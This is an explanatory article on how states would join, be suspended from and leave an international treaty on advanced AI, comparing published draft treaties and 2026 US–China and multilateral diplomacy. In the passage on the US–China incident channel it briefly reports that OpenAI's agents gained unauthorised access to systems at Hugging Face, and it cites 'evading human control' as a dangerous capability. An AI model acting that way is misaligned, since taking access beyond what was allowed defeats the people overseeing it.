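# Joining, keeping and losing membership in an international treaty on advanced AI

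## AI treaties and the vocabulary of membership

An international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be a written agreement, binding under international law, by which states limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. Its membership rules would set out who can join, what a state must show first, what the other members can do if it breaks its commitments, and how it can regain its rights. Researchers and campaign groups have published drafts and outlines of such a treaty, while governments have mostly issued declarations and held dialogues. No AI treaty in force appears to cover the whole sequence from admission to suspension and return, so most evidence on how these steps work has to come from older regimes in arms control, aviation, finance, trade, product certification and sport.

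### What such a treaty would regulate

"Advanced AI" has no settled legal definition. Treaty proposals generally aim at something close to the "frontier AI models" in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper defines these as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks) whose dangerous capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security. Its examples of such capabilities include designing chemical weapons, exploiting holes in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control.

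That definition is hard to turn into a treaty rule because it depends on what a model could do, which nobody knows until someone has trained and tested it. A rule that applies before training needs a quantity the developer can state in advance. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer has to plan and pay for it beforehand. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

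Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. Training it would take about 950 years on a single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about five weeks on ten thousand such chips.

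Nearly every discussion of how to enforce a compute limit therefore involves chips. An arithmetic operation leaves nothing for an inspector to find, whereas ten thousand specialised processors occupy a large building, draw a lot of power and come from a handful of manufacturers. Governments can count them and, as the United States already does, license their sale. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the US company Nvidia, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. That same week the US Commerce Department moved to restrict chips in overseas data centres from which Chinese entities rent computing power. Renting would also be a problem for a treaty, since the state where the chips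 are located may not be the state whose company trains the model.

A treaty cannot rely permanently on compute or chips to regulate AI. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a compute threshold fixed in a treaty's text becomes outdated unless somebody has the power to revise it. Control over chip supply can weaken too. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese firms build their own chips. President Trump made much the same point in an NPR report, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), saying that if the US does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

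AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and develop methods for testing them. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) recount that the US government set up its institute in November 2023 to improve the understanding of advanced AI and to protect Americans from its threats. Britain also opened one, and at the second AI safety summit, in 2024, other governments committed to building their own. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but "AI safety institute" remains the general term. For the most part, these bodies examine models with the developers' cooperation and cannot forbid their release. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, wants governments to turn them into independent regulators with enforcement powers above certain compute thresholds. Even without those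 powers, an institute matters for treaty membership, because a state without one may have nobody able to show that its developers comply.

### How a state becomes bound

Most of the vocabulary of treaty membership comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. After negotiators agree on a text, states sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's contents, but it does oblige the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote in its parliament. A state that missed the signing stage can accede, which means joining a treaty that others have already negotiated or signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification but takes one step instead of two.

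A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind, typically once a set number of states have ratified. From then on, each state that has given its consent is a party, and every other state is a non-party, including one that signed but did not ratify. When joining, a state may try to attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provision for that state alone. Some treaties forbid reservations.

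The Chemical Weapons Convention, an existing arms control treaty, illustrates nearly every term. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, after the required 65 ratifications and a further 180 days. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, so it is a signatory and a non-party. Syria never signed but acceded in September 2013, and the Convention became binding on it a month later. The Convention does not allow reservations to its articles.

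Details like these would be politically important in an AI treaty. If entry into force required ratification by both the US and China, either country could hold up the treaty indefinitely. If it required only a certain number of ratifications, the treaty could enter into force without binding any leading developer. If the text allowed reservations, a state could join but exempt its military programmes.

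### Treaties with and without an organisation

Some treaties impose obligations without creating an organization to oversee them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it has no secretariat, inspectors or council. When a party seriously breaches such a treaty, the others fall back on general treaty law. Under the Vienna Convention, they can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all parties. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. These remedies are blunt, because suspending a test ban with a state that has just tested a weapon mainly releases the other side from its own promise.

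Other treaties also create an organisation, and the states that belong to it are called "members". The organisation has an assembly or council in which states vote, staff who can carry out verification (the collection and checking of evidence that states keep their commitments), and often money, data or technical help to share out. Membership therefore gives a state rights that the other members can withhold. Suspension ordinarily means withholding those rights while the state's duties continue.

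A treaty body can have power over its members' conduct without having power over who joins, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members can restrict or suspend the rights of a party that fails to correct a breach. Every party to the Convention automatically becomes a member, without a vote, and cannot be deprived of membership. An AI treaty's drafters would have to decide on admission controls and penalties for members separately.

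### Open entry and strict entry

Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs and in return gives its members a vote, shared safety research and access to a pool of computing power. If any state can join just by depositing a document, the treaty will admit some states that cannot comply, for instance because they have no law that lets inspectors into private data centres, and perhaps some that never meant to comply. These states will still be able to vote and use the pool. A government that intends to cheat will also learn, as a member, what the inspectors look for. The members that do comply will have less and less reason to continue.

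If a state must show a working inspectorate, a law that makes companies report, and satisfactory tests of its largest developers before it can join, the states that pass will probably be rich and well administered, and most of them will have no frontier developer. Dangerous development will continue outside the treaty, and some of it may move there to escape the rules. How much this matters depends heavily on which states are missing. The leading developers are in the US and China, so a treaty with 150 parties that lacked both would reach only a small part of the activity it was meant to govern.

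Defenders of easy entry can reply that membership makes a state better able to comply. Members receive inspectors and technical help, and a ministry that has to file reports every year acquires people who know the subject. Defenders of strict entry can answer that existing members have the most leverage over a state before they admit it, while it still wants something from them. Much of the disagreement is about whether states fail to comply more often because they are unwilling or because they are unable, since help given to members can fix inability but does little about a government that has decided to cheat. Trials before admission, provisional statuses with fewer rights, and suspensions with a defined route to reinstatement are all attempts to avoid choosing outright between easy and strict entry.

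### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The US and China have so far dealt with each other directly. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In Washington in September, they named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), and the White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

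The channel still lacked a shared definition of an AI incident. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in The Tribune, contrasts this with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which it says worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Specialists who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA disagreed about which AI incidents would be reported. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected a notification when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July at the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would exclude many of the events Triolo had in mind. Triolo added that each government would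 first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report, and technical staff to run the channel, possibly within the existing safety institutes. That amounts to a capacity requirement, and neither government has announced any way of checking whether the other meets it.

Before the presidents met again, on 19 November in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and to share ways of testing advanced systems. VOA (2026) reported that the incident mechanism was not yet operational and that officials relied on direct contact. After the talks, Bessent instead said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Its scope is also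 unclear, because Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

Trump announced a day later that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ noted that he gave no details of their content, timetable or method of application. Neither KJZZ nor AsiaOne reported that the incident channel had launched. The two presidents were next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. On this evidence, a treaty with institutions looks some way off, especially because Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA reported.

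A larger group of governments has urged UN member states to consider a new international body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026. It had the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The proposed body would write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The leaders also ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same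 day.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported that Stubb also prefers that model, inside the UN, but has left the form open so as not to lose governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for any slowdown in development. The US, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea still did not sign. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. This is an early form of open entry, in which endorsement requires little of a state, but the states with the leading developers are still absent.

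The San Francisco Declaration, which the US State Department announced on 15 November, has a selected group of ten signatories: the US, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All of them take part in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, VOA reported. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and the declaration's framework also covers the ports, energy systems and networks that AI supply chains depend on. VOA's account includes no limits on what anyone may train or deploy. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groupings. Only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have put their names to both this declaration and the September Call.

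| Initiative (2026) | Legal force | Rule on admission | Rule on suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No treaty announced | None; two states only | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November | Oral, by Bessent's account | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Not binding | Open to further endorsement, without a test | None |
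| San Francisco Declaration, November | No binding force reported | None reported, though every signatory belongs to Pax Silica | None reported |

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes the Call as non-binding and says it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects on society, was harsher in November about the declarations that AI summits have issued since 2023. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) summarises it as finding that they have neither legal force nor normative effect. Denying them any normative effect may go too far, because non-binding texts have prepared the ground for binding ones before. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did so for the two human rights covenants of 1966, although that took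 eighteen years. For actual rules on joining, readers have to look to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a full treaty, and to the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has promoted.

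## What published AI treaty proposals say about joining

Researchers outside government have written about membership of an AI treaty in more detail than any government has. Five of their proposals take different approaches: a treaty open to any state that caps training compute, a scheme for certifying states, a coalition run by the US and China, a treaty with a conditional pause, and a framework convention with later protocols. Only the compute cap and the US–China coalition are drafted as full treaties with numbered articles. No state has put any of the five into practice, so the evidence that they would work comes mainly from the older organisations and treaties they borrow from.

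### A compute cap that any state can join

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a complete treaty text of fourteen articles, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. Article II requires each party to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that cap and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, risk assessments and information security. Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence for both civilian and military purposes, regardless of how little compute they need.

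Article XIII sets few conditions for joining. Any state can sign before the treaty enters into force, signatories then ratify, and other states can accede. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. For a state that ratifies or accedes later, it takes effect on the 30th day after that state deposits its document with the UN Secretary-General. Existing parties do not vote on new members, and no one checks whether a new member can locate or inspect its own data centres.

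Two ratifications is a very low threshold for entry into force, given that the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. It makes sense if the first two states are the US and China, since the cap would then bind most frontier developers within two months, but Article XIII doesn't name them. If Iceland and Fiji ratified first, for example, the treaty would be in force but would restrain no frontier developer. It would still give other governments a treaty to accede to and a yearly conference in Geneva at which to debate it (Articles III and X).

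A new party gets no transition period. Article V obliges it to report the size and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips, in a form that others can verify. The text leaves open who would verify the reports, because Article VI commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith towards an international agency, which would also adjust the thresholds. Until the agency exists, the yearly conference reviews the thresholds, but the text has no voting rule, so it is unclear how the parties would settle a disagreement about them.

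Article IV comes closest to a conformance trial. Each party must develop an emergency plan and test it at regular intervals to show that it can detect and halt dangerous development, for instance by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the cap, or by cutting off access to a dangerous model. This capacity is worth testing, but the state is tested only after joining, designs and grades its own tests, and faces no consequence if it fails.

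Members gain little that outsiders lack. They can use an international hotline (Article VIII) and take part in the conferences, but Article VII commits the parties to work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. A government that stays out would therefore enjoy whatever safety the cap provides, and perhaps a share of the benefits, while its own developers continued their work.

### Certification of states

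*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much stricter approach, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify whole jurisdictions, meaning states with their laws and regulators, and leave those states to license individual firms and models. The scheme excludes AI that a government builds directly for its military or intelligence services. It is based mainly on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which audit how well states oversee airlines and ships, and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which audits how well states control money laundering.

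The proposal has no article numbers, but a state's path through it is fairly clear:

1. The IAIO writes minimum standards with national regulators and firms, once states broadly agree on what the minimum should be.
2. A state that wants certification puts the standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it licenses the development and deployment of models above a level such as 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre-grade chips.
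3. The state either sets up a regulator to monitor its firms or asks the IAIO to monitor them on its behalf. Imposing penalties remains the state's job in both cases.
4. The IAIO assesses whether the state has adopted the standards and whether it can reliably enforce them. The second part would probably use a list of outcomes, as the FATF does with its eleven "immediate outcomes".
5. If the state passes, the IAIO certifies it. Other participating states then admit its AI products, and it meets one of the conditions for buying advanced chips from them.
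6. The certified state applies the same restrictions to others. It refuses goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and it may refuse to export chips and models to them.
7. The state has to stay in full compliance to remain certified. If it loses its certificate, the trade laws of the other states shut it out of their markets.

The certification scheme from Trager and colleagues is the nearest published model of a status that a state earns by passing a test and can later lose. They only sketch how a state would lose it, and don't say who would propose withdrawing a certificate, whether the state would get a warning and time to fix the problem, or how it could earn the certificate back. They also include no intermediate status for a state that meets most of the standards. The FATF has something similar in its "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls, which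 Trager and colleagues describe as the FATF's version of certification.

The sixth step is meant to solve an old problem with enforcement. When a state breaks an agreement, each of the others would prefer that someone else bear the cost of punishing it, so often nobody does. Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which, after some lead time, a state must write the trade restrictions into its domestic law to be certified itself. Punishment then happens by default, and governments that want to spare an offender have to organise a change in the rules. This version requires more political will from the founding states at the start. If a state with a large market later left, others might follow, and the scheme could fall back to its weaker version or collapse.

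A harder problem is that customs officers might not be able to apply the restrictions. An airport can refuse a plane from a country with poor aviation oversight because the plane's origin is known, but accounting software written with help from an uncertified state's model looks like any other accounting software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export control frameworks would have to evolve. The threat of restrictions looks more credible for exports of chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers, than for imports of AI products.

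The restrictions would also have to comply with trade law. Trager and colleagues think they probably would, because World Trade Organization rules allow measures necessary for safety, provided they aren't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A tribunal would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. It would be hard to show that a ban contributes much if nobody can apply it consistently.

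The scheme may appeal to a state with leading developers mainly because it protects secrecy. The state's own regulator inspects its firms, so no international official needs to see their algorithms. A poorer state would be drawn by the monitoring service, which would spare it the cost of building and updating a technical agency, and it could also ask for help with its laws. Trager and colleagues cite the Kyrgyz Republic, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the US joined the UN aviation agency's staff to train officials after an audit in 2016.

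Trager and colleagues are less definite about who would run the IAIO. They consider a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership, and point out that states could set it up without a treaty. In that case a state would be certified instead of acceding to a treaty, and it might have no say over the standards, since certification would not by itself give it a seat on the board. For the board, they suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. States without frontier developers would also need seats, or they would have little reason to regard the standards as legitimate.

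Trager and colleagues draw their evidence that the approach works from the older regimes. By their figures, the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, and civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a vast increase in passengers. The FATF figure is good evidence that states will change their laws to keep a good rating, but weaker evidence of less money laundering, which Trager and colleagues note is inherently hard to measure. The accident figures also reflect improvements in aircraft over the same period.

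### What became of the 2023 proposals

Both proposals are now mainly of historical interest. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and states to agree on the structure of the regime within six months of it. They noted that in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the UN aviation agency. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November 2023. It produced a declaration, and several countries then set up safety institutes, but the IAIO has not been created. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026 revives only the idea of a body that writes standards, without certification or trade restrictions.

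Miotti went on to lead the campaign group ControlAI. No government appears to have used his text as a basis for negotiation, but his cap of 10^24 FLOP reappeared two years later in a much more elaborate draft.

### A coalition led by the US and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They want nearly every state to take part. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the US and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

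Articles II and IV sort training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone in a member state can train a model without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state reports the run beforehand, with all its code and data, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the coalition's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

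The 2025 draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. This addresses a problem in Miotti's 2023 text, which bans even the possession of models above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A state that joined Miotti's treaty today would have to remove software from its own citizens' computers. Under the 2025 draft, the state would let citizens keep the models but stop large modifications to them.

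The two texts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a government could read the definition literally and argue that its training runs contain hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

The draft backs up these limits with a hardware rule in Article V, which requires any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. A small group with hidden chips could therefore break the reporting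 rule quite easily, but would find it impractical to break the ban.

The fifteen articles don't specify how a state joins, and they have no accession clause, required number of ratifications or entry test. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it must then update at least every 90 days. It must also create or empower an agency to police restricted research (Article IX). The 120-day deadline works for founding members, but a real treaty would need to specify whether it has already passed for a state that joins in the fifth year or restarts on the day that state joins.

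Scher and colleagues also consider a tiered deadline, with ten days for sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, a further 30 days for sites of more than 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller sites. This would suit an inspectorate that is still recruiting and training staff. But it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites, which are already harder to find.

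The draft applies something like a capacity test to facilities rather than to states. Under Article VII, parties accept continuous verification of how they use the chips in declared facilities, and if the technical body can't get sufficient assurance about a site, the chips there must be switched off. A state with weak institutions could therefore join immediately, but its data centres would sit idle until someone could monitor them properly. This avoids the choice between easy and strict entry, at least for a treaty about hardware. It helps less with the research restrictions, which have no equivalent to switching off chips.

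#### What members gain and who decides

Under Article I, only parties to this coalition may own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips, or carry out activities that are acceptable only under international supervision. Article VI presumes that chip sales between parties will be approved and that sales to non-parties will be denied. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a positive incentive to join. They also mention sanctions against states that need more persuasion, and Article XII authorises force as a last resort.

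Sales of chip-making equipment face a stricter rule and require a consensus decision based on the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help and then withdraw. In effect, a newcomer could be a party for most purposes but still have to earn the coalition's trust before it receives this equipment, which is the most durable benefit. Scher and colleagues don't call this conditional membership, and they set no criteria for when a state has earned enough trust.

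This consensus is initially between the US and China, the only starting members of the Executive Council created by Article III. The Council appoints the head of the technical body, adopts the budget (which only Council members fund) and can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may attend selected Council discussions by invitation, send a representative to the division that handles research restrictions, and propose amendments, which the Council doesn't have to adopt. The Council's own amendments take effect as soon as its members agree (Article XIV). Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention, an amendment doesn't bind an existing party that hasn't accepted it, so a country that joins would give up this protection.

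A country such as France would be joining a treaty that the United States and China could rewrite without its consent. Any French training run above 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. They accept that the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other rich or well-armed states, will join only if it suits their interests, and they leave the Council's eventual membership to negotiation. Because countries that join give up so much control, that negotiation would probably decide which ones joined.

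It matters how quickly the limits can be changed, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years, a 10^24 FLOP limit would allow models as capable as those that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A state that joins therefore accepts the method for setting the limits as well as the current limits.

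Taiwan needs a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and many states don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could similarly take on the duties of a party to an AI agreement without the formal status.

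#### The staged version

Appendix C of the draft describes how the US and China could reach the full agreement in stages instead of signing it all at once. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. In Stage One, the two countries issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track chips, declare a limited amount of what they find and fund research into verification, while other interested governments begin talks. In Stage Two, the two countries set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before very large training runs. Other states take part through joint declarations and voluntary commitments, and may draw on pooled resources. The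 later stages build up to the full agreement.

Under this scheme, diplomacy in 2026 is somewhere in the first two stages. The US and China have a dialogue and plan to set up an incident channel, but they have not announced any exchange of data-centre locations or advance notice of training runs.

Appendix C phases in the treaty as a whole, with everybody's commitments growing over time, rather than phasing in each member as it joins. This could make late entry harder. The US and China would have had years to get used to declarations and then notifications before the limits took effect. A state that joined at the end would face the full obligations without that practice, unless the treaty gave it a shorter version of the same sequence.

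### A treaty with a conditional pause

*Conditional* has a different meaning in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends after reviewing earlier proposals. There it refers to a pause in development that depends on findings about an AI system. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could impose the pause if the risks turned out to be unacceptable.

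Conditional membership, as most organisations would understand it, means that a state has fewer rights because of a finding about that state. This is separate from requiring a developer to stop, and either can easily happen without the other. Suppose Canada is a full party and a Canadian developer's new model fails its audit. The developer has to stop, but Canada keeps its vote and its access to shared benefits, and may well be an exemplary member because its institute found the problem. Now suppose a state has joined without any qualified auditors. It might have no vote for the time being, even though nobody on its territory is training anything dangerous.

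A conditional pause makes joining easier, because a government that thinks the warnings about AI are exaggerated can sign in the belief that the pause will never come. Under a fixed cap like the one in the 2023 text, it would have to give up large training runs on the first day. With a conditional pause, the disagreement comes back later as a dispute over whether a given result is "unacceptable", when a powerful company has a finished or nearly finished model and a lot of money at stake. Much then depends on whether the institute with the final say belongs to the developer's own government.

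That also suggests a reason to combine the two kinds of condition. A pause that depends on audits is reliable only if the auditors are competent, so the treaty would need a way to tell which states have competent auditors. An entry test for safety institutes would be one way, and the treaty could let other members' institutes audit a state that hasn't passed yet.

### A framework convention with later protocols

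*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, examines the prospects for a more gradual method, a framework convention on AI. A framework convention is a treaty that states general aims and sets up a regular conference, usually with a secretariat. Specific limits come later, in protocols that each state ratifies separately.

The standard example is the pair of treaties on the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) committed its parties to research and cooperation but didn't limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two and a half years later. A state can't join the protocol without also joining the convention, but it can join the convention alone and accept the protocol's stricter obligations later. An AI version might begin with incident reporting and a shared vocabulary, then add one protocol on testing and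 another on training compute.

A convention with separate protocols lets each state choose its level of commitment without any state having to judge another. A state that joins only the convention is still a full party to it, in good standing. This is a big diplomatic advantage but also the method's main weakness, as the climate negotiations showed. The US ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding emission targets. Similarly, almost every state could sign an AI convention while the state whose participation mattered most stayed out of its compute protocol.

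Delay is the other worry. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If that rate holds, the compute needed would fall about sixteenfold in the time it took to get from the ozone convention to its protocol, and ozone was a quick case. Drafters could shorten the gap by negotiating the first protocol alongside the convention. They could also require new members to choose at least one protocol when they join, which would restore a modest entry requirement. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is called a framework convention, so governments have at least shown that they can conclude one.

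### Where the texts stop

How much detail each proposal gives on joining seems to depend on which existing institutions it was modeled on. Miotti drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and colleagues refer to both throughout. Those treaties are meant to include every state and don't test applicants before they join, and the two AI drafts don't test them either. Trager and colleagues copied bodies whose job is to audit states, so their proposal includes an assessment but very little on withdrawal. Withdrawal terms matter less when states can set up the scheme without a treaty.

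The table compares only these three because the conditional treaty and the framework convention are design recommendations without membership clauses. "None" means the text has no such procedure. The reinstatement row has the most "None" entries, which follows from the row above it. Scher and colleagues let the Council impose extra monitoring or take away a violator's chips (Article XI), but not suspend a member's rights, so there is no need to decide when to restore them.

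| Step | Miotti: compute cap | Trager and colleagues: certification | Scher and colleagues: US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | None; self-run emergency tests after joining (Article IV) | Assessment of laws and capacity to enforce them | None; sites that can't be verified switch off their chips (Article VII) |
| Conditional status | None | None | None; case-by-case approval for chip-making equipment (Article VI) |
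| Recognition | None | Certification opens other participants' markets | None; American and Chinese inspectors both approve monitored runs (Article IV) |
| Suspension | None | Loss of certification implied, no procedure | None; other measures under Article XI |
| Reinstatement | None | None | None |
| Exit | Six months' notice (Article XIII) | None | Twelve months' notice and removal of chip clusters (Article XV) |

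## Who may apply and who decides

Of the five published proposals, only the certification scheme allows an applicant to be rejected, and it leaves open who would decide. Existing treaties and organisations have much more definite rules. Some are open to every state, some admit outsiders only by invitation, some put each application to a vote, and some make the applicant negotiate its own terms of entry.

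| Route | Who can block an applicant | What the applicant must show | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to every state | Nobody | That it is a state | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Invitation | Any existing party | No set test | Council of Europe convention on AI |
| Vote of members | Enough members to defeat the motion; at the UN, also any permanent member of the Security Council | That it is able and willing to meet its obligations | United Nations, International Atomic Energy Agency |
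| Negotiated terms | In practice, any member | Laws and concessions that satisfy the members | World Trade Organization |

### Open to every state

Under a fully open treaty, a state deposits a document with the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty's records, and becomes a party after a fixed delay. Miotti's compute cap would work this way. An applicant has to prove only that it is a state, though this is sometimes difficult. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary of the Chemical Weapons Convention, follows the General Assembly's view of which applicants are states, so Palestine could join the Convention in 2018 without being a full member of the UN.

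The Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, is the closest thing to an open organisation for AI. Before the signing, Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said that membership would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. None of the signatories belonged to the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *Waico* pointed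 out.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, 38 countries had signed. Yicai (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described all 38 as founding members and said China hoped more would join. A government that missed the ceremony therefore lost no status by signing later.

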